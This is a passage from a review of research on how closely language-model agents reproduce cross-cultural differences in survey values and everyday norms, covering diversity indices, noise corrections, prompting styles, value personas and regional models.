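Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most diverse model, scored 36.12. Its corrected score is √(36.12² − 4.57²) = 35.8 with the lowest of the nine noise floors and √(36.12² − 15.21²) = 32.8 with the highest. Subtracting the highest floor directly would have given 20.9. The correction matters more for groups with low scores. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score drops from 20.44 to 19.9 with the lowest floor and to 13.7 with the highest, although the highest floor probably doesn't apply to it because of its lower temperature.

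Xu and colleagues offer the floor as a reference and warn that noise and cultural differences may not separate cleanly. On a scale from 1 to 4, noise can only raise the answers of an agent whose typical answer is 1 and lower those of an agent whose typical answer is 4, so it brings the two closer together on average. The floor also comes only from agents assigned to China, and a model may be more or less consistent when it answers for Nigeria. Within these limits, the test strengthens the case that agents are less diverse than the modes of their cultures, since removing noise lowers the agents' scores.

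### Other indices and the copied agent

Adding an exact copy of an agent can lower both pairwise and structural diversity, even though the group keeps all its original values. If a group has two agents 0.6 apart, both scores are 0.6. With a copy of one agent added, the three pairwise distances are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so pairwise diversity falls to their average, 0.4. The two links in the minimum spanning tree are 0.6 and 0, so structural diversity falls to 0.3.

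Ecologists face the same problem when they compare species diversity, and some of their indices apply directly to groups of agents. One is Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected distance between two agents drawn at random with replacement. For N equally weighted agents, it equals pairwise diversity multiplied by (N − 1)/N.

An effective number expresses a group's diversity as the number of completely different agents that would be equally diverse. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold developed a family of effective numbers that account for how similar species are. If similarity is one minus distance, one of them is 1/(1 − Q), where Q is Rao's index. The Vendi Score, an index from machine learning, is also an effective number. Its calculation starts with a square table of the similarities between all agents, with each entry divided by the number of agents. The table's eigenvalues add up to one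 and show how the group's variety is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy, so it is highest when they are all equal.

The next table gives each index for the two agents alone, for the group with a copy, and for a group whose third agent is at a distance of 0.6 from both others (own calculations).

| Index | Two agents | With a copy | With a distinct third agent |
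|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise diversity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Structural diversity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Leinster–Cobbold effective number | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| Vendi Score | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.59 |

Rao's index and the two effective numbers rise when a newcomer with a different outlook joins a group of two agents, and fall only a little when the newcomer is a copy of one of them. They fall because one outlook then belongs to two of the three agents and so has more weight. If the two identical agents share the weight of a single agent, all three indices return to their values for two agents. Pairwise and structural diversity do not reflect a new outlook at all.

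Whether a copy should lower the score depends on the comparison. If a system has two Brazilian agents and one Chinese agent, the human reference also contains the Brazilian modes twice, so both scores fall and the comparison remains fair. If the agents represent Brazil, Mexico and China but the Brazilian and Mexican agents give identical answers, the model has erased a real difference, and the score should fall to show this. Pairwise diversity therefore works well enough for a fixed list of cultures with a matching human reference. Effective numbers are more useful for comparing groups of different sizes, or for tracking an open platform as agents join and leave.

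System Neural Diversity, a measure from research on teams of robots, is also an average over pairs, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when the copy is added. Its advantage is that it compares the probabilities with which two agents would choose each action, rather than single actions. Applied to a survey, it would give five identical Chinese agents a diversity of zero, because their probabilities are the same even when their sampled answers differ. This would remove the noise floor. The measure requires either access to the probabilities, which Abels and colleagues read directly from their models, or enough repeated answers to estimate them.

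### Can survey answers from models be trusted?

All these indices assume that an agent's answers reflect something stable. The test with five Chinese agents gives them all the same wording, so it measures how much their answers vary under that wording but cannot detect errors the wording causes. A model that favoured the first option whatever the question would have a low noise floor and appear very reliable.

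The form in which a model receives information affects its answers, so where it places a country depends partly on how the researcher writes the prompt. Abels and colleagues gave models the survey answers of real respondents, either as raw examples or as short descriptions of the values behind them. The models made substantially smaller errors with the descriptions when predicting national averages on other questions. Adding a respondent's nationality made a large difference with the raw examples but only a modest one with the descriptions.

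Diversity scores have some protection against this. If a phrase moves every agent up by one option, the distances between the agents stay the same, provided that none reaches the end of the scale. Alignment does change, since each agent has moved relative to its own culture. Diversity scores become unreliable, however, when the wording overrides the cultural instruction. If all the agents choose the first option on certain questions out of habit, their differences on those questions vanish, and the score shows compression unrelated to values. Reversing the order of the options would reveal the habit, because an agent with a settled view would change its answer from 1 to 4 to keep the same view, while an agent with a habit would still answer 1.

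A harder problem is whether stated values predict what an agent does. Questionnaires have well-known limits for people too, but Taras and colleagues cite reviews in which people's cultural values predict outcomes at work better than demographics or personality do. Agents need separate evidence, and there is reason for caution because Atif and colleagues found a mismatch between the values agents were assigned and their conversations.

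Xu and colleagues leave open whether the uniformity they found extends to everyday dialogue, reasoning about norms or behaviour on platforms where agents interact. Their budget vote asks agents to make choices, but it is not an independent test of conduct, because each of the 13 projects corresponds to a theme of the World Values Survey and the prompt again asks for priorities commonly associated with the agent's culture.

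The best argument for survey questions is that large samples of people have answered them, so the agents' answers can be compared with human ones in a way that free conversation doesn't allow. Low diversity on a survey is good evidence that a model's answers, when it is given only the name of a country, differ less across cultures than people's typical answers do. It is weaker evidence about how the same model would behave with a detailed persona or a real decision to make, because the richer context could bring out differences that a country's name alone does not.

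## Survey experiments on agents that do not interact

Agents that answer a questionnaire separately cannot copy one another, so any similarity between their answers comes from the model or from how researchers question it. Such surveys therefore show how much a model's answers vary by country, but not whether those differences affect the agents' decisions or last once the agents read one another's answers.

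### Five cultures on 18 models

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues tested three models from each of six families. Each model's scores come from 1,115 answers, 223 from each of the five agents. The human levels are 44.07 for pairwise diversity and 39.37 for structural diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with 36.12 and 29.60, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored lowest, with 20.44 and 16.19. The average pairwise score across the 18 groups is 28.75, or 65% of the human level (own arithmetic).

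The table gives the pairwise scores, with each family's models in order of release.

| Family | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o mini: 25.46 | GPT-5 mini: 31.43 | GPT-5.4: 25.06 |
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku: 28.85 | Sonnet 4.5: 26.57 | Opus 4.7: 28.44 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 36.12 | 3 Flash: 33.21 | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 32.55 |
| Grok | Grok 3: 25.18 | Grok 4: 30.60 | Grok 4.3: 27.42 |
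| Qwen | 2.5-32B: 20.44 | 3-32B: 24.61 | 3.5-27B: 29.82 |
| Llama | 3.1 70B: 34.98 | 3.3 70B: 33.21 | 4 Scout: 23.60 |

The newest model has the highest score only in the Qwen family, and GPT-5.4 scores well below the older GPT-5 mini. Xu and colleagues conclude that greater general capability does not naturally bring more diversity. That is a fair reading, but the scores don't show a decline in newer models either. The six oldest models average 28.5 and the six newest 27.8, and if release date made no difference, the newest model would score highest in about two of the six families by chance (own arithmetic).

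Some families also mix models of different sizes, such as Gemini Pro and Flash-Lite. Where size stays roughly constant, diversity rises steadily across the three Qwen models (27 to 32 billion parameters) but falls slightly between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (both 70 billion). The newest models in the experiment date from April 2026.

The models fall further short of humans on structural diversity, where they average 59% of the human level. The six distances outside the minimum spanning tree average 69% of their human counterparts (own arithmetic). This suggests that models understate the differences between similar cultures more than those between very different ones. However, the closest cultures in a model's answers may not be the closest in the human data.

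### Alignment and diversity across models

The correlation between alignment and pairwise diversity is −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to 0.37. This interval includes both a fairly strong tendency for better aligned groups to be less diverse and a moderate tendency for them to be more diverse. Alignment would account for about 31% of the variance in diversity in the first case and about 14% in the second. With only 18 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.47 for its interval to exclude zero, and narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would require nearly 100 models (own arithmetic). Models from one family probably resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is likely to be greater.

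The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence of a relationship, as Xu and colleagues say in their results. Eighteen models are too few to support their summary that the two scores are "largely uncorrelated". The correlation of −0.909 that Zhang, Xu and Zhang found across six models is just as uncertain, with an interval from about −0.99 to −0.37 (own arithmetic). The two intervals overlap, so a moderate negative correlation would fit both results. The studies also used different models and scoring methods, so the results could differ because the underlying correlations do.

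The results for two individual models are better evidence for measuring diversity separately from alignment. Grok 3 has high alignment but a diversity of only 25.18, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest diversity and relatively low alignment. Sampling noise alone does not easily explain the 11-point difference in diversity. Anyone who chose between the two by alignment would pick Grok 3 and get a group with much less disagreement.

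Xu and colleagues also compared these two models question by question. Grok 3's agents stayed close to both their cultures and one another on more questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents disagreed with one another and strayed from their cultures on more questions. High alignment with little disagreement can be accurate, since all five cultures may have the same most common answer to a question. Comparing the diversity of the agents' answers to each question with the human level would show where Grok 3 erases real differences and how much of Gemini's additional disagreement has no counterpart in the survey.

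### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A single diversity score cannot show whether a model's differences are between the right countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measures the size and the placement of the differences separately. Its human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated behaviours in 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park.

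The researchers gave four models the name of a society and asked them to predict the average rating that people there would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. Xu and colleagues tell the model to answer as a respondent rather than predict an average.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the magnitude and pattern of differences between societies in a model's estimates with those in the survey means. They measured magnitude by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey means, and pattern as the correlation between the two sets of numbers. For example, suppose people in three societies give arguing at a party average ratings of −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5 scores 0.5 for magnitude and 1 for pattern, while a model that estimates 1, 0 and −1 scores 1 for magnitude and −1 for pattern. The table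 gives averages over the 150 scenarios, along with versions that correct for sampling error.

| Model | Magnitude | Corrected magnitude | Pattern | Corrected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

All four models estimate the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, or about half after correction. They also get the pattern of these differences wrong in many scenarios. Depending on the model, 49 to 66% of the scenarios have a pattern correlation below 0.30, a level at which the estimates would account for only 9% of the variation between societies.

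The models are much better at judging which behaviours people accept in general. Within a society, their estimates correlate with the survey ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 across the scenarios. Their ratings vary more between behaviours than people's do, by a factor of 1.33 to 1.58. So the models are not simply choosing numbers near the middle of the scale, because that would shrink the differences between behaviours as well as those between societies.

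Accuracy varies greatly with the behaviour. GPT-5's pattern correlation averages 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models do better on behaviours that respondents identify as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviours, which would give models more to learn from. They treat this as provisional, since the study covers only 15 behaviours.

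Eriksson and colleagues noticed the compression and the link with vulgarity in the GPT-5 results. In April 2026, before questioning the other three models, they preregistered both as predictions, with rules for deciding whether each held. Both held for all three models. The weak pattern correlations also appear in all four models, but they were not part of this test.

The human benchmark is also limited because its participants were volunteers rather than representative samples, and on average 70% of them were students. Several checks suggest that the sampling does not explain the results. For the average scenario, the students' means correlate with those of the full samples at 0.98 across societies, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its pattern correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The same survey's national averages for belief in God, freedom of choice and gender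 equality also correlate with those from representative surveys at 0.73 to 0.85.

The compression is stronger than in the five-culture experiment, where the models kept 65% of human diversity on average. But the two percentages come from different measures, and Xu and colleagues chose countries with large contrasts. The choice of societies and scenarios also matters. Eriksson and colleagues found magnitudes of 0.53 to 0.68 in a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios. In that subset, GPT-5.4's magnitude was 0.53 when they averaged five answers per question, but random variation raised it to about 0.64 when they averaged two. Xu and colleagues used only one answer per question.

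### Prompts in local languages

The main prompts were in English, so the results may understate the models' knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test for 16 societies, using the language of each society's survey. Pattern correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Magnitudes rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.58–0.82, which removed 22 to 69% of the shortfall.

The larger differences were not always more accurate. A further test covered Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, and prompted the models about every society in each of the four languages. When Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted in each society's own language instead of English, the spread of its estimates nearly doubled, from 0.41 to 0.80 of the human level. To check whether the additional spread matched real differences, the researchers calculated how much the estimates rose for each one-point rise in the survey rating. For Claude, this figure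 barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. It rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell for GPT-5, but with only four societies, all these changes are uncertain.

One possible reason is that a model uses the rating scale differently in each language. If it gives slightly higher numbers in Turkish than in German, the Turkish and German agents will seem to disagree even where the two societies agree. A group whose agents each answer in their own language could therefore score higher on diversity without representing its cultures any better.

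Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because both received the same Arabic questionnaire. A model given this wording can separate the two only by what it associates with each country. If a model fully recovered the survey differences, its estimated difference would change by one point for every point in the survey. The estimates changed by only −0.02 to 0.10 points in English and −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so none of the models recovered the differences in either language. The comparison leaves out kissing, the behaviour on which GPT-5 had done best, because the survey has no Saudi data on it. Even so, a user would probably learn very little from a group with an Algerian and a Saudi agent about how everyday norms in the two countries differ.

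### Answers without a named society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate all the scenarios without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society. For the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest, at an average distance of 0.16 points, and the United States was second at 0.17.

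The models' default ratings were not especially close to those that Americans actually gave. Across the four models, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in how closely its actual ratings matched the defaults. The defaults therefore resemble the models' portrayal of Americans more than they resemble Americans' actual ratings.

Naming a country moves a model's answers away from its default, but the estimates for different countries remain too close to one another. The estimates for the 90 societies do not cluster around the American ones, as they would if the model started from American norms and adjusted them too little. Depending on the model, the United States ranked between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the other societies.

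### Missing knowledge and poor elicitation

Eriksson and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between two explanations for the compression. A model may lack information about particular societies, or it may have it but fail to use it in response to the prompt. Poor use of the rating scale could also contribute.

Even a well-calibrated forecaster who lacked knowledge would compress the differences between countries. Someone who knows nothing about two countries should give the same estimate for both, and someone who knows a little should put them only slightly apart. Squared error is smallest when the spread of the estimates, as a fraction of the real spread, equals the correlation between the estimates and reality. The models' pattern correlations average 0.23 to 0.33, so their estimates should have roughly 23 to 33% of the measured spread, but they have 43 to 49% (own arithmetic).

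By this standard, the models' estimates differ more between societies than their accuracy justifies. Widening these differences to match the human spread would raise the diversity score but also increase the errors. A user who wants a panel of agents with realistic disagreement may still prefer the wider spread, though it would add no information about the societies.

There is also good evidence that the way a model is prompted affects its answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 countries, in the language of each country's interviews. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from the country, and another asked how someone from the country would answer. The researchers measured how much each prompt reduced the distance between the model's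 answer and the distribution of human answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country.

With GPT-5.4, the distance started at about 0.34, and role-play reduced it by 0.031 and forecasting by 0.073. Forecasting also did better than role-play with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while the two were equal with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least three of the models therefore had information about these countries that the role-play prompt did not bring out. Xu and colleagues used a role-play prompt, so a forecasting prompt might bring their agents closer to the survey.

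It is less clear whether this would also make the agents more diverse, because Wedgwood and colleagues measured closeness to each country rather than differences between countries. Eriksson and colleagues already used a forecasting prompt, and their models still showed less than half the human differences. When they instead asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a given society, the magnitudes on a sample of 30 scenarios rose from 0.39–0.46 to 0.46–0.55. Better wording may recover some of the missing differences, but neither prompt came close to recovering all of them.

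The models also seem to know the famous contrasts between countries much better than the finer ones. In the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, prompting helped most on religion, where differences between countries are widely known. Trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 overestimated the trust of Indian respondents and missed the high level of trust that Chinese respondents reported. Improvements were also small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, whose values differ less from the models' default answers.

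It is easier to show that a model has knowledge than to show that it lacks it. If a new prompt makes a model recover the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the model must have had the relevant information, but even after ten prompts fail, another might succeed. The evidence so far suggests that poor elicitation explains part of the compression and that limited knowledge probably explains much of the rest.

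### Training that narrows a model's answers

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on judgments of which responses people or other AI systems prefer. Researchers often call this step alignment too, but it is unrelated to how closely a model's answers match a culture's survey answers. If raters tend to reward the same safe responses, preference training might make a model's answers more alike.

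Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of open models, with one model in each pair given preference training. In one task, they asked simulated people which colour they associated with each of 199 words, and repeated the question to see how consistent each simulated person was. Their measure of diversity compares the variation between people with the variation in one person's own answers. Real participants scored 15.82, higher than any of the models. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about half a point on average. The models without it also scored low, so preference training can explain only a small part of the gap with people.

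In the other task, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. These judgments were used to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it by about 0.08 in the models, and only a few models without that training reached the human level. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the tasks did not compare countries.

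Murthy and colleagues also found that putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question raised diversity more than adding a demographic persona did. As with the local-language prompts, the greater diversity produced by changing the prompt may not reflect the identities the agents are meant to represent.

Models from different companies can give similar responses, which might point to a wider cause. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. For a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. They suggest that companies may use similar data or train on text from one another's models, but they do not establish the cause.

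In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) seriously criticize the evidence for this uniformity. They point out that *Artificial Hivemind* does not compare the models' responses with human responses to the same requests. They also found that 20 to 32% of response pairs with different ideas exceed a similarity of 0.8 because both responses answer the same request. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed that level two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to settle whether the models are unusually uniform, but they show that prompting alone can increase the measured variety, which suggests that training has not removed all the alternatives from the models.

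Repetitive responses are also a different problem from compression between cultures. A model could repeat one answer for Nigeria and another for Brazil every time, yet keep the full difference between the two countries. The models' ratings vary widely across everyday behaviours, which is another reason to doubt that a general narrowing explains the compression. Training can erase cultural differences, as it did in the six small models that Zhang, Xu and Zhang trained on survey answers, but those models were trained on the survey itself rather than on preferences. A direct test would ask a model the same questions about the same countries before and after preference training, and compare the size and pattern of the differences between countries.

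## Experiments on how the agents are built

Most of the groups described so far use one agent per country, the same model for every agent and a short instruction that names the country. Researchers have changed the models, the choice and number of cultures, the instructions, the language and the training. Several of these changes raise diversity, but it is often unclear whether the added disagreement has anything to do with culture.

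### Mixed backbones

Xu and colleagues let the agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand each run on any of their 18 models, and scored the diversity of all 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) possible groups. The agents answer separately, so the Nigerian agent's answers don't depend on which other agents are in its group. The researchers therefore needed only one answer sheet for each model and culture, 90 in total, and each group combines five of these sheets, one per culture. All 1.89 million diversity scores come from the same 3,240 distances between sheets (own arithmetic).

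The most diverse mixed group scored about 37.8 on diversity, 1.65 points higher than the most diverse single-backbone group. People scored 44.07, so the best mix closed about a fifth of the gap. The best-aligned mixed group gained 1.51 points of alignment. Between these extremes, one mixed group beat a comparable single-backbone group by 3.18 points on diversity and 1.21 on alignment.

Some of this improvement is built into the search. The 1.89 million assignments include the 18 single-backbone groups, so the best result can't be worse than the best of those. A group's alignment is the average of its agents' scores, so the best-aligned mix uses the best-aligned model for each culture. Average alignment across all the assignments is exactly the same as across the 18 single-backbone groups, because every answer sheet appears equally often. Users who choose models at random should therefore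 expect no gain in alignment.

Such a large search also inflates the winner's score through luck. If the 18 models were equally diverse and their scores differed only through random sampling, picking the luckiest set of answers for each culture would still beat the luckiest single-backbone group by roughly 0.7 points, assuming a noise floor of 10 (own rough estimate). The real models differ, so luck probably matters less. But the search also favours models that answer erratically. Of two groups with a cultural diversity of 33, one with the lowest noise floor that Xu and colleagues measured would score 33.3, and one with the highest would score 36.3. Asking the winning agents all the questions again would remove the luck, but erratic models would keep their advantage.

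### Disagreement between models that has nothing to do with culture

Two models may disagree about abortion or immigration whichever countries they represent. If the Brazilian agent runs on one model and the Chinese agent on the other, this disagreement counts towards the diversity score as if it were cultural.

To measure it, researchers could assign all five agents to China, as in the noise test, but run each on a different model. If those agents had a diversity of 20, subtracting the squares, as in the correction for noise, would reduce the best mixed group's score from 37.8 to about 32. Xu and colleagues have the necessary answers, since 18 of their 90 sheets come from Chinese agents, but they don't report the distances between those 18 sheets. No other published study seems to have run this control.

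The nearest substitute is *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which gave six models the same country personas and measured how far their answers to a moral questionnaire were from those of people in each country. For the Egyptian persona, the distance was 0.35 on a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and 4.79 on one with 7 billion. For the Nigerian persona, the distances ranged from 0.54 to 3.74 across the six models. Because each persona's distances are measured from the same human answers, these gaps show that agents with the same nationality can disagree strongly when they run on different models.

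Models also differ when nobody assigns them a country. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. By our calculation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, were about three units apart on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad describe a smaller distance, 2.4 units, as comparable to the distances between countries.

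Part of this difference is instability. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the model's variation across repeated runs to its variation across 30 versions of the instructions, and divided the total by the spread between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across runs + variation across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. In those cases, a single answer is weak evidence of how one model's views differ from another's. The sum is a deliberately strict measure, because independent sources of noise partly cancel out. But the researchers had little or no control over random variation in the commercial models, so they probably underestimated the noise for those models.

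A model's size may affect the values it expresses more than the company that made it does. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found larger differences in expressed values between sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, than between Llama 2 and Mixtral. A group of large and small models could therefore score as diverse because of model size rather than culture.

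*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the responses of 21 models with the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, and found substantially more variation among the people. Together, these results suggest that mixing models adds some disagreement, but that an unknown share of it is unrelated to culture and the total is still less than the variation among people.

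### Which cultures, and how many

Xu and colleagues also kept one model per group and varied the cultures. They formed all 11,628 possible groups of five from their 19 cultures on each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most diverse group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model, and most groups scored between 20 and 30. The original five cultures scored 25.06 to 32.55 on these models, so choosing the best five adds only about three or four points.

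A low diversity score can be accurate. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States probably have more similar values than the original five countries, and a faithful group of agents should reflect that. Each group's score is therefore most useful when compared with the human score for the same five countries. Without that comparison, a designer who picks cultures to maximize diversity may just be picking the ones that the model exaggerates or answers for inconsistently.

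Xu and colleagues increased the group size from 2 to 19 agents. At each size, they compared the highest diversity that any selection of cultures reached among agents with the highest reached among people. The gap widened as the groups grew, which they describe as an increasing amplification of homogenization.

That description is misleading, because adding agents who don't interact cannot make the existing ones more alike. Pairwise diversity averaged over all possible groups of a given size is the same for every size, since each pair of cultures appears equally often. Only the best group's score changes. The gap can still widen, as an invented example with four cultures shows. Suppose people from any two of the cultures are 40 points apart, while a model puts one pair 36 points apart and the other five only 20.

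| Number of agents | Best group of agents | People | Shortfall | Average over all groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0 | 40 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 40 | 37% | 22.7 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 40 | 43% | 22.7 |

With two agents, the search finds the one contrast that the model gets nearly right. Larger groups have to include cultures that the model makes too similar. The widening gap in the real data probably has a similar cause, which fits the earlier evidence that models reproduce famous contrasts between countries more accurately than finer ones. The result is still a useful warning that a small, well-chosen group can make a model look better than it is, but it is not evidence that large groups are harmful in themselves.

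Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, more directly compared the effect of adding agents with the effect of varying them, though on reasoning tasks rather than values. They used three small open models on seven sets of questions with known answers, in areas such as mathematics, logic and medicine. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. When voting, sixteen identical agents got 65.3% of the answers right. Eight agents with different personas (such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician") matched that score, as did four agents on different models and two agents that differed in both.

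Part of this advantage may come from the baseline, which averages the three single-model groups instead of using the best one. A mixed group can gain simply by including the strongest model. The study also measured how varied the agents' written reasoning was, using an effective number calculated like the Vendi Score. On a set of science questions, using different personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while using different models raised the number only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. So even on questions with right answers, more varied text was not reliably more useful. Value questions have no answer key, so the agents' variety can only be checked by comparing it with how people differ.

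### Prompts that name a country

The wording of the cultural instruction is the easiest thing to change. Wedgwood and colleagues, who compared role-play and forecasting, also tested two weaker cues. One was to ask the question in the local language without naming a country. The other was to add that the user came from the country, as in "I am from Kenya", without saying whether this should affect the answer. The table gives each prompt's improvement over asking in English without naming a country. Negative figures mean the model's answers moved further from people's answers.

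| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

On ordered questions, the distance is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the length of the scale. It can't be zero when people disagree, because the model picks a single option. If 40, 10, 15 and 35% of people choose the four options, the best single answer still has a distance of 0.42 (own example). So the improvements are a little more impressive than they look next to the starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37.

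Forecasting did better than role-play in all 13 countries with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 with Qwen and in 7 with Claude. The improvement was largest in Jordan with every model except Claude. In Great Britain, Canada and the United States, forecasting made Qwen's answers less accurate than its default ones.

Movement is also a poor guide to accuracy. When GPT-5.4 forecast people's answers, its answers moved by 0.261 on average but came only 0.073 closer to the survey. The rest of the movement either overshot the survey answers or went in an unhelpful direction. Agents that move far from a shared default can therefore score as diverse without becoming more accurate. Wedgwood and colleagues did not measure the distances between countries, although their 21,008 responses would allow it.

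Refusals can also distort the scores. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions under the forecasting prompt, mostly because it refused to answer in certain languages, especially Arabic. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. Xu and colleagues' procedure compares two agents only on questions that both have answered, so an agent that refuses the most divisive questions would lower the group's measured diversity.

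Studies agree less about how much the exact wording matters. Abels and colleagues tried 14 versions of their instructions and found only modest differences in accuracy. But nearly all of these versions told the model to play a person, so the experiment barely compared role-play with forecasting. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared six prompt templates and also found that the template had a small effect relative to the choice of cultures. It seems that rephrasing a role-play instruction changes the results much less than asking for a prediction can.

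### Personas built from survey answers

Abels and colleagues described people's values to the model instead of naming a country and relying on what the model had learned about it in training. They took the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and had a language model write a one-sentence description of every possible answer. Each persona consists of ten of these sentences, one for each of a real respondent's answers. To simulate Ghana, they turned each respondent they drew from the Ghanaian sample into a persona, had the model answer new questions as that person, and averaged the resulting probabilities over all the personas.

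They tested this on 35 other questions from the survey, about topics such as work, politics, trust in institutions and divorce. Nine of the ten countries and territories lie on the outer edge of the map, where values are most distinctive, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The researchers compared the value personas with prompts that asked for a typical human, a typical person from the country, or a person with a given age, education and other demographic traits. They measured error as the gap between the predicted and actual national averages, expressed as a share of the scale.

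The value personas gave the smallest error for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly, and the accuracy gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries shrank substantially. Larger models tended to make better use of the personas, whereas size made no clear difference when the prompt only named a country. A fairly small number of personas produced most of the improvement.

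The researchers then widened the spread of the answers with the two-step correction from the earlier example. If p_k is the model's probability for option k, and r_k is the option's number, the corrected probability is

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here T controls the flattening and β restores the original average.

The information about Ghana comes from the survey, so these results aren't evidence that the models themselves contain more of it than other studies suggest. The method needs survey data from every country it simulates, and it helps most when a designer has those data but lacks answers to some further question. Some of the test questions are also similar to the ones used to build the personas. For example, a model given how important God is to someone can make a good guess about how often that person attends religious services.

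The study measured the error for each country rather than the distances between countries. Smaller errors should bring those distances closer to the truth, but the inequality relating alignment to diversity shows that this guarantee can be weak. A simple extension would compare the distances between the ten simulated averages with those in the survey.

The personas do not work equally well in every country. The question about whether people prioritize material goals, such as economic growth, or postmaterial ones, such as more say for citizens, made predictions much more accurate for Japan and Sweden but less accurate for Colombia and Puerto Rico. All ten questions helped on average, so using the same ten for every country would improve accuracy overall but reduce it in some places.

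### Regional models and local languages

Researchers can train cultural differences into the models themselves. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) proposes combining a large general model with several small ones, each trained on texts from a particular community. The large model can summarize the small models' comments (Overton pluralism), follow the most relevant one (steerable pluralism), or combine their answers into a distribution (distributional pluralism). Such a system is a mixed-backbone group whose models are meant to differ culturally.

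Later tests of regional models have been disappointing. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three regional models with their four general models, using the same forecasting prompt and measure of improvement.

| Language | Regional model | Its improvement | The four general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Jais-2-8B | −0.022 | 0.036 to 0.121 |
| Russian | YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 0.010 | 0.023 to 0.081 |
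| Hindi | Airavata | 0.031 | 0.032 to 0.108 |

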